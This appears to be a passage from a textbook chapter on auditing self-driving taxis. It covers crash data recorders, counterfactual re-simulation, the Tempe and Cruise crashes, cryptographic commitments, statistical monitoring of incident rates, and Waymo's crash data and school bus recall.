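Any layer of the driving system could have caused the delay, so the taxi has to record what each one received and produced. Each missing item leaves a question about the cut-in that nobody can answer:

| Record | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Was the other car visible, and when did it start to move sideways? |
| Detected objects and their predicted paths | Did the software miss the car, or detect it and predict that it would stay in its lane? |
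| Planned path and speed | Did the planner call for braking too late? |
| Commands and the vehicle's response | Did the brakes do what the planner called for? |
| Software and map version | Is this the system that passed the tests before release? |
| ODD status | Was the taxi inside its design conditions, and did the software register this correctly? |
| Remote assistance | Did a person in a control room influence the manoeuvre? |
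| Synchronised time | Which event came first, and how long did the response take? |

A list of detected objects can't replace the sensor data. If the list contains no car, either the lane was empty or the software missed a car, and the auditor needs the images to find out which. But an engineer who has the sensor data and the exact software version can regenerate the list, provided the software always gives the same output for the same input.

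Differences between clocks are easy to overlook because every log has timestamps. Suppose the camera log puts the cut-in at 10.0 seconds and the brake log puts the first braking at 10.4 seconds. If the two clocks may differ by up to 0.2 seconds, the true response time could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so the auditor can't tell whether the taxi met the half-second response time assumed in the earlier RSS example.

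Outsiders may be unable to read even a complete record. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that crash data are often stored on several devices. They add that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain the data and special software to interpret them. Some of the data may also be proprietary. An auditor should therefore have the file formats and a description of every variable before the first crash.

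### Crash recorders, the UN system and the ethical black box

Most cars already have an event data recorder (EDR). NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a US rule, explains how it works. The recorder keeps the latest readings in temporary memory and writes them to permanent memory after an event, typically one severe enough to fire the air bags. A capacitor supplies backup power in case the crash cuts off the battery. The older US standard required five seconds of data before the crash, at two readings a second. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 6.9 metres between readings.

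Researchers at Virginia Tech found that the five-second record missed the start of evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes in which a vehicle left the road. Twenty seconds would have covered the drivers' actions in 90% of the cases they studied. NHTSA's rule therefore requires 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with a general compliance date of September 2027.

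SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommendation from an engineering standards body, still favours a five-second record for automated vehicles. It argues that no facts show a longer record would change any crash analysis. The original cut-in, with the other car doing 40 km/h, is a counterexample. A taxi that never reacted would hit that car after 5.4 seconds, so a five-second record would begin with the car already in the lane. The auditor could not tell whether the car had cut in or been there all along.

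Even with a longer record, an EDR would not be enough to audit an ADS, because it records speed and braking but not which objects the ADS detected or what it planned to do. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of advice to the British government, add that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may be too mild to trigger an EDR. Under the EU rules for cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, the record also omits location, date and time. This protects drivers' privacy but makes it harder to match the record with a traffic light's log or a call to a control room.

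Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 require a separate data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD records a time-stamped flag when the state changes, such as when the ADS switches on, the vehicle leaves its ODD or the system starts an emergency fallback. A triggering event such as a collision also starts a detailed recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Chen and Hynd explain that the flags can show who was driving, and therefore who is liable, while the detailed data help regulators compare what the system did with what it should have done.

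In April 2026, UNECE published a correction to the draft, making camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In May, it published a proposal for the same interval in the companion global technical regulation. Seven seconds would capture the entire original cut-in, with 1.6 seconds to spare.

The trigger is a bigger problem for an auditor than the interval. A taxi that comes within one metre of the other car fails the two-metre criterion without touching anything, so a recorder triggered only by a collision would keep no detailed data. The UN working group was still discussing near misses in March 2026, according to session notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) lists fire-resistant storage as another unresolved issue in its notes from February. Without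 such storage, a battery fire caused by a crash could destroy the record of that crash.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a more general recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators can find out why the system made a particular decision.

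| | EDR | DSSAD | Ethical black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of detailed recording | Usually a severe crash | A triggering event, such as a collision | Continuous |
| Main contents | Speed, throttle, braking | Changes of state, vehicle motion, sensor information, images | Sensor data and internal states |
| Use in the cut-in | How fast the taxi was going and when it braked | Whether the ADS was driving and what happened around the collision | Why the software chose to brake when it did, including in near misses |
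| Status | Standard in new cars | Part of the 2026 UN rules | Research proposal |

The ethical black box suits an audit best because it records ordinary driving, and auditors need those records to check criteria about how a vehicle normally drives. But a large neural network has millions of internal values at every moment, and recording them does not explain a decision, because someone still has to choose which ones are relevant.

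### An audit in three parts

Winfield and Jirotka later joined a larger group that placed the recorder within a wider scheme. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, proposed three principles for highly automated systems whose failures could seriously harm people:

- Assessments: developers identify the risks before deployment and document how they reduced them.
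- Audit trail: the system records its actions and their context, so that investigators can analyse failures and near misses.
- Adherence: the system complies with the rules of the place and the industry in which it operates.

Independent auditors would check all three against pass-or-fail rules. This follows financial auditing, in which outside accountants check a company's books against common principles. Falco and colleagues want three groups to enforce the scheme. Insurers could refuse to cover a fleet without an audit, courts could treat an audit as part of the care they expect from a company, and government agencies could require audits by law.

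Falco and colleagues illustrate the insurers' interest with the example of a flat tyre. A garage repairing the tyre knocks a self-driving car's sensors out of alignment, and the car later crashes. Even a perfect log of the drive might not reveal the cause, so the audit trail also has to cover maintenance and identify who worked on the vehicle. They stress that investigation depends on people, who interpret the recorder's data alongside witness statements and physical evidence.

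The proposal leaves the hardest choices open. Each industry would decide what its recorders should hold, and the yes-or-no rules depend on someone writing precise criteria. The proposal acknowledges that the framework still needs testing on working systems.

### Rerunning an event with one factor changed

A record shows what happened. To find out whether the taxi's delay caused the collision, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. Counterfactual re-simulation does this by rerunning the recorded event with one factor changed:

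1. Load the recorded scene, along with the software, map and settings the taxi was using.
2. Rerun the event unchanged. The simulated taxi should start braking after 1.5 seconds and hit the car at a closing speed of about 20 km/h. If it doesn't, the analyst has to explain the difference before going on.
3. Change one factor, for instance by making the taxi start braking after 1.0 seconds.
4. Let the scene develop from there in closed loop, with the other road users following a stated model of how they would react.
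5. Repeat both versions with a range of plausible values for anything the record leaves uncertain, and compare how often they end in a collision.

If the taxi had started braking half a second earlier in the cut-in, it would have had 6.7 metres of the gap left at that point. It needs 4.3 metres to match the other car's speed, so it would have stayed 2.3 metres clear, which also meets the two-metre criterion. On these assumptions, the earlier braking would have prevented the collision.

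The analyst has to rerun the version of the software that was running at the time. If a newer version avoids the collision, that may show that the company has fixed a fault, but not what the fault was. The reruns also have to be repeatable, or the analyst at least has to know how much their results vary. If 90 of 100 unchanged reruns end in a collision and only 12 of 100 do with earlier braking, the late braking probably made a large difference. If only half of the unchanged reruns end in a collision, either chance played a large part or the simulator lacks something that mattered in the real event.

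The model of other people's reactions is usually the weakest part. In this case, the analyst can reasonably let the other car repeat its recorded movements, because its driver had little reason to respond to a taxi braking behind it. The same assumption would be wrong for a car following the taxi, as the rear-end collisions in log replay showed.

It would also be wrong if the analyst wanted to know whether sounding the horn would have helped. The other driver might have sped up, or braked in alarm. If that driver had braked at 4 m/s² one second after the cut-in, the taxi would still have hit the car at a closing speed of about 14 km/h, even with its earlier braking. The analyst should report the results for several reactions and explain which the evidence supports.

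### Tempe, 2018: a detection that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the system's logs to reconstruct the last seconds:

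| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
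| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ended; warning sounded and the SUV began to slow down |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a newly detected object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The one-second delay was meant to prevent unnecessary emergency braking after false alarms.

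The SUV's system first detected the woman it hit from some 110 metres away, and braking at 7 m/s², the system's limit, would have stopped the SUV in about 28 metres. A conventional crash recorder would have shown that the SUV was travelling at about 44 mph and hardly slowed before the impact, and an investigator might have concluded from this that the sensors failed to detect her. The record of detected objects and predicted paths led investigators to examine the software's design instead of the sensors.

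The driving logs covered only part of the event. A camera inside the SUV showed the operator repeatedly looking down, and the NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her phone. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

The investigation also included counterfactual simulations. Volvo's emergency braking had been disabled while Uber's ADS was driving, so Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on and 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The SUV avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Varying her movements was sensible because a slower vehicle would have given her more time to walk clear. But Volvo was assessing its own product, so an independent rerun would have been stronger evidence.

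Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the change helped in this scene, but it would be weak evidence about other scenes because the engineers knew about this one when they revised the software.

### San Francisco, 2023: a record that regulators did not fully get

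On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was. Cruise published Exponent's analysis in January 2024 with a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

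The taxi's cameras and logs had recorded all this. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in its suspension order of 24 October 2023 that the video Cruise showed it the day after the crash ended at the first stop, and that it received the full footage ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that employees had intended to let the full video "speak for itself" in meetings with regulators, but that internet problems probably kept some viewers from seeing it clearly. The employees did not bring up the dragging themselves.

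Cruise also omitted the dragging from a written crash report to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The regulators depended on the company to select, play and describe its own evidence, and better sensors or more storage would not have changed that. Access to the original files would have let them find the second movement themselves, whether or not the company had a duty to report it.

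The crash also shows why a recording should continue after the impact. SAE's recommendation covers impact and rollover sensors for up to 250 milliseconds after a crash, and a recorder that stopped there would have missed the dragging. The UN's seven-second interval is much better, but the recording would still end too early if the vehicle moved off ten seconds after the crash, unless the movement triggered another recording.

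### Showing that the tested system is the one that ran

Even if an auditor receives a complete log and a copy of the software, the company could have tested one version and put another on the road, or altered the copy after the collision. Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues address this kind of problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article about automated decisions such as visa lotteries and tax audits.

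They argue that, because tests cover only some possible inputs, designers have to build a program so that others can verify what it does with the rest. For example, if every braking command has to pass through one short routine that caps it at 8 m/s², an auditor can check that routine to prove that no command exceeds the cap. If the limit depends on thousands of interacting conditions, even a million tests may not prove that it always holds. Publishing the source code is not enough either, because readers cannot tell whether it is the code that ran.

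One of their remedies is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before release, the company calculates

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*),

where *m* is the file containing the software and map, *r* is a long random number, and *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The company publishes *c* but keeps *m* and *r* secret. After a collision it gives them to the auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with *c*. In practice, nobody can find a different file that gives the same fingerprint, so a match shows that the company has not changed the file. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against *c*.

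The match is evidence about safety only if the laboratory that tested the taxi calculated the fingerprint from the copy it tested. The auditor also needs evidence that the taxi ran that file. A tamper-resistant chip could check the software whenever the taxi starts and record a signed fingerprint of it in the log. The auditor could also feed the logged sensor data into the committed software and see whether it produces the logged commands.

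Kroll and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a committed program produced a given output without revealing the program. This would protect trade secrets, but for a large neural network that makes many decisions a second, the proofs would take far more computation than the driving itself.

Commitments can also protect the log. If the taxi sends an outside body a fingerprint of each second of video while recording, a file that ends too early will not match the full series of fingerprints. In the Cruise case, this would have exposed a shortened file, but not the playing of only part of the video over a shared screen. It also would not reveal data that was already false when it was logged.

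### Learned systems, privacy and the cost of storage

Formal verification works best when designers can state exactly what a program must do. Nobody can define exactly how a pedestrian looks in a camera image, so an auditor can't prove that a neural network will always recognise one. Commitments still work for such a network, because its parameters are stored in a file, but they show only that the company used the system it claimed to use. Uber's software could have passed that check in Tempe, because it was designed to discard an object's history.

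Retraining changes the fingerprint completely, even if the taxi drives almost exactly as before. The auditor can tell that the tested version is no longer on the road, but not whether the change matters. A company that updates its fleet every week therefore needs to record which tests it repeated for each version.

A complete record can intrude on people's privacy. A taxi's outward-facing cameras film people who never agreed to it, and its location log can show where passengers live. Falco and colleagues want companies to publish anonymised records so that outside researchers can learn from failures. But blurring a pedestrian's face changes the image the network receives, so a rerun on the public copy may give a different result. A workable compromise is to publish the blurred version and keep the original sealed for authorised investigators, with a cryptographic commitment to show that nobody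 has altered it. Companies have to keep the records long enough for an injured person to bring a claim.

Storage costs depend mostly on the raw sensor data. Suppose a taxi's sensors produce one gigabyte a second and it drives for ten hours a day:

| What the company keeps | Data per taxi per day |
|---|---|
| All sensor data | 36,000 GB |
| Sensor data for 20 events of 14 seconds | 280 GB |
| A random 0.1% of sensor data | 36 GB |
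| A continuous list of 200 objects, ten times a second, at 100 bytes each | 7 GB |

Keeping everything would take 36 million gigabytes a day for 1,000 taxis, which is hard to justify. The last three rows together would take less than 1% of that. An auditor could use the continuous list to count near misses that no trigger caught, and the event recordings to reconstruct events in detail. The random sample is meant to capture objects the software failed to detect, which are missing from the list and often don't set off a trigger. It would contain only about 0.1% of these moments, so an auditor could use it to help estimate how often the software misses common objects, but rarely to explain a particular event.

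## Comparing predictions with the record on the road

With good records, a company can check whether its taxis behave on the road as it predicted from simulation. The prediction has to be specific. For example, a company might predict that software version 7, on city streets with speed limits up to 60 km/h, will have at most one incident per million miles in which a taxi comes within two metres of a car that cuts in. This specifies the event, the conditions, the software and the rate, so anyone with the mileage and the logs can compare the prediction with what happened.

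Researchers have begun to derive such rates from simulation. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives of Autoware Universe, which crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the planning software perfect information about its surroundings, so the figure leaves out failures of perception. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* converts pass/fail results from 118 test cases into an accident rate by weighting each case and accounting for the distance driven. Road data could contradict either figure only if a fleet drove with the same software.

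### What a match or a mismatch means

| | Few failures on the road | Many failures on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Few predicted** | The claim stands for now. How much that is worth depends on the miles driven. | The claim is wrong. The auditor looks for the cause and rechecks other claims that rest on the same simulator. |
| **Many predicted** | The simulator may be too pessimistic, or the dangerous situations may not have come up yet. | The simulator was right. The auditor asks why the company released the system. |

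A match between the forecast and the road record can be weak evidence when the fleet has driven few miles. If the forecast is one event per million miles, a fleet that has driven 100,000 miles will probably have had no events. Even if the true rate were ten times the forecast, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of having had none.

Two errors can also cancel out. The company may have expected ten dangerous cut-ins per million miles and a failure in 10% of them. If the taxi actually meets twenty and fails in 5%, the total is still one failure per million miles, although both estimates were wrong. The predicted and actual totals might then no longer match in a city with more cut-ins. An auditor should therefore check the number of encounters and the share of failures separately against the predictions.

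The second row of the table is nearly empty in practice because companies rarely release a version they expect to fail. Road data can therefore reveal failures that the predictions missed, but it rarely reveals false alarms, where a predicted failure would not have happened. To look for false alarms, a developer can test a rejected version on a track or with a safety driver.

### How many events are too many

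Even if the forecast is right, the number of events will vary by chance. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*k* events) = e^−*λ* × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *λ* is the expected number, which is the forecast rate times the distance. For the first million miles, *λ* is 1. The chance of three or more events is one minus the chance of zero, one or two:

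1 − e^−1 × (1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 0.08.

So a fleet that meets its forecast exactly would still have three or more events in its first million miles about 8% of the time. Twelve events in five million miles are much stronger evidence against the forecast:

| Miles | Expected events | Observed events | Chance of at least this many if the forecast is right | 95% interval for the true rate per million miles |
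|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 5 million | 5 | 12 | 0.5% | 1.2 to 4.2 |

The second row has a lower observed rate, 2.4 per million miles instead of 3, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for it. The 8% is not the probability that the forecast is right, which also depends on how good the evidence was before release.

The company has to decide in advance how many events will make it act. If it raises the alarm after any month with three events in a million miles, a fleet that meets its forecast has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With a threshold of four events, that chance falls to 21%, but if the true rate has tripled, the company has only a 35% chance of noticing in a given month. A threshold of ten events in five million miles is better on both counts, giving a false alarm 3% of the time and detecting a tripled rate 93% of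 the time. But a fleet with a tripled rate would have about ten more events than forecast while the company waited for the data.

Whether to wait for more data before acting depends on how serious the harm is. Ten extra breaches of a two-metre margin may be tolerable. Because ten extra injured pedestrians would not be, the company should restrict the service after three such injuries while it investigates, even though chance could still explain them. For very rare events, a single one may be enough to justify a restriction. If the forecast is one death per 100 million miles, the chance of a death in the first million miles is about 1%.

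Restricting the service is often quicker than repairing the software. In a 2026 recall of Waymo taxis that could drive into standing water, NHTSA recorded that the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps before it had a final remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after it emerged that its vehicles could enter closed construction zones at speed, according to NHTSA's notice of that recall.

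### Why minor events give earlier warning

Suppose a company expects ten light contacts per million miles and one death per 100 million miles, and a fault doubles both rates. After one million miles, an alarm set at 16 contacts would detect the change 84% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. For deaths, the same test would take a billion miles. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would need about five years.

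*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made the same point about 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators on board. That distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events, and Waymo used those rates to track improvements.

Minor events are a reliable guide to deaths only if the two rise and fall together. A fleet that parks more carefully could have fewer scrapes and still misjudge pedestrians at night. A fall in minor events therefore does not prove that the risk of death has fallen, though a rise is a good reason to investigate.

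UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects such measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to correct the system or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average waiting time for a taxi, has no such link. With made-up thresholds, the taxi's indicators might look like this:

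| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi keeps two metres clear of cars that cut in | Breaches of the margin | 1 per million miles |
| It detects those cars in time | Cut-ins detected more than half a second late | 1 in 1,000 |
| It waits for stopped school buses | Buses passed with the stop arm out | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Remote staff give it correct advice | Answers that a second reviewer finds wrong | 1 in 1,000 |

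The lower rows matter because a late detection or a wrong answer usually has no consequences, so the company can count hundreds of them before one contributes to a crash.

Vadlamani and colleagues similarly describe auditing after deployment as a statistical problem of monitoring whether a system violates its constraints. Regular practice is less advanced. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a report on a European research project, calls safety assessment of vehicles in use conceptual and "not yet operational".

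### Finding out why a prediction failed

If twelve events occur where the company forecast five, the count alone does not show what went wrong. At least six explanations are possible, and each leaves different traces:

| Cause | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Changed software | The log shows a different version from the one tested, and the tested version handles the recorded event correctly |
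| Operation outside the ODD | The logged road, speed or weather is outside the design conditions |
| Scenario left out | No test resembles the event, and the simulator reproduces the failure once someone adds it |
| Wrong frequency estimate | The taxi fails as often per encounter as predicted, but meets the situation more often |
| Inaccurate simulator | The simulated taxi passes the same event that the real one failed |
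| Poor criterion | The taxi met the criterion, but the result was still dangerous |

The software version and the ODD are sensible first checks because they require only the logs. The auditor can then compare the number of encounters with the forecast, which assumed ten dangerous cut-ins per million miles and a 10% failure rate, or 50 cut-ins and five failures in five million miles. If the logs contain 120 cut-ins and twelve failures, the forecast had the right failure rate but underestimated how often cut-ins occur. If they contain 50 cut-ins and twelve failures, the taxi failed in 24% of them, and the auditor should suspect the simulator or the choice of tests.

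Counterfactual re-simulation can help separate those two. If the simulator reproduces the failures from the recorded scenes, it could have predicted them, and the developer never ran the right scenarios. If the simulated taxi passes, something in the simulator, such as its brakes or camera images, is probably too favourable. Several causes may be present at once, as when a scenario is missing from the tests because the simulator cannot represent it.

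Regulators ask for the data that these checks need. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA asked which software version was running in each incident, what the ODD was in each area and whether the vehicle was inside it. It also wanted the times of requests to remote staff, the planned and predicted paths synchronised with video, every relevant simulation and its criteria, and every relevant design change since March 2020. It asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate per encounter.

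### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo has published the most road data on driverless cars. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that study divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

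Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes, and they include crashes that were not the taxi's fault. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
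|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes came from intersections, where Waymo had 15 crashes instead of an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

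The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious and labels it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. For deaths alone, 271.3 million miles is just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated even a fleet with no deaths would need.

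Critics have questioned the human benchmark more than the crash counts. For most of this period, companies had to report even slight contacts to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report their crashes. Waymo corrects the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The correction may be wrong for particular cities, but the human rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to explain the whole difference.

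Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so human drivers nationally have 1.9 crashes per million vehicle miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its own vehicles, which makes the higher figure the fair comparison. Using the lower one would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is relative to human drivers.

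An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), avoided the correction for under-reporting. The researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Because the judgement is subjective, at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

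Collision Repair Mag reports a count of 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 crashes in 222 billion human miles. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile, and chance variation in the 64 crashes alone gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or fewer would change the result by nearly half.

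The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They cover different outcomes and years, and they use different benchmarks. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo does this because dense districts have more crashes, which is sensible, but the weighting comes from a statistical model that its own researchers helped develop. Waymo publishes the mileage by location, so an auditor can repeat the calculation with other weights.

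Some objections are harder to settle. Taxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be injured, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes in its article on the IIHS study. The study also left out freeways, where 22% of police-reported crashes involving human drivers happen. And all human drivers may be the wrong comparison group for a taxi service. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco instead. Waymo replies that no public data cover such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

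Little of Waymo's advantage comes from its cars being new. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. But it does not test Waymo's simulations, because it compares the taxis with human drivers, not with a forecast. If Waymo had predicted 60 injury crashes and the taxis had 183, the fleet would still be 82% better than human drivers, but the prediction would be wrong by a factor of three. Waymo describes its road data as a check on its safety case after deployment. To check the simulator against these data, an auditor would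 need the injury rate Waymo expected before each release.

### The taxis that passed school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving past such buses. The fault is a useful test of in-service monitoring because it caused no collisions and so could not show up in crash rates.

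Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The software had long included a feature to keep the taxi from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes began to classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the taxi would drive on.

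| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case; field monitoring picks it up |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
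| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's monitoring caught the first known event without relying on a citation or a complaint, and the rising rate of such events led engineers to the cause. But 38 days passed between that first event and the decision to fix the software, and another 18 before every vehicle had the fix. The company linked 12 citations to the fault. Until the fix was in place, it could have kept its taxis away from school bus routes at the relevant hours, much as it later kept them away from flooded roads. The Austin school district had asked it to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as an NHTSA official noted in an email to the company (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

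The recall report does not explain why the tests before release missed the behaviour. Perhaps no scenario kept the taxi waiting behind a bus for long enough, or perhaps one did but the simulated bus did not trigger the new prediction. An auditor would need the list of tests and a rerun of a recorded encounter to tell which.

In December 2025 Waymo said it believed its updates would fix the problem, according to Michigan Public (2025). But the incidents continued. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 19 by late November and 23 by the time federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry on 23 January 2026.

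At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo taxi in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The taxi then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November fix could not have prevented this, because the taxi had stopped correctly and moved only after the assistant's wrong answer. A count of passed buses alone would not distinguish the two faults.

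Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. A criterion of "no worse than human drivers" might therefore have excused the taxis, even though they broke traffic law. A fixed rule is the better criterion here because it is clear and there is no good reason for a machine that recognises the bus to break the rule.

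In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story. Waymo replied that it had improved the vehicles' behaviour around buses and had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post.

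Both statements could be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since. If there had been 10 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 15 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 60%. Citations are a poor measure too, because they depend on a camera or a police officer catching the taxi. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate. The agency needs the number of encounters before and after the fix, and also the cause of each later incident, because even one with the original cause would show that the fix was incomplete.

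### Whether old evidence survives a software update

The August release raises a problem for every figure in this section. Waymo accumulated its 271.3 million miles with many software versions, and the current version has driven only some of those miles. On a strict view, each release is a new system that needs its own evidence.

The school bus fault is good evidence for that view. The engineers changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, and the fault appeared in an old feature for giving way to priority vehicles. If they had retested only the part they changed, they could have found every prediction reasonable and still missed the error in how the taxi responded. The problem is worse in learned systems, because retraining a network to recognise cyclists may also change how it recognises buses.

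But a developer who had to start again from zero could rarely release anything. Even Waymo's fleet needs over a year to drive 275 million miles, and by then the software would be out of date. The rule would also keep dangerous software on the road. Waymo took 18 days to validate and install its school bus fix. If it had needed a year of testing, its cars would have kept passing school buses in the meantime. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that corrections to a deployed system have to be quick, which rules out rebuilding it from scratch.

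The usual alternative is regression testing, in which the developer reruns tests that the old version passed and looks for new failures. Evidence about unchanged parts then carries over to the new version. Waymo approves each release candidate separately, and it argues that good results on the road build confidence in the approval process as well as in the software. If twenty releases have all done as well as the process predicted, the twenty-first probably will too. By the 3/*n* rule, though, twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 15% of releases.

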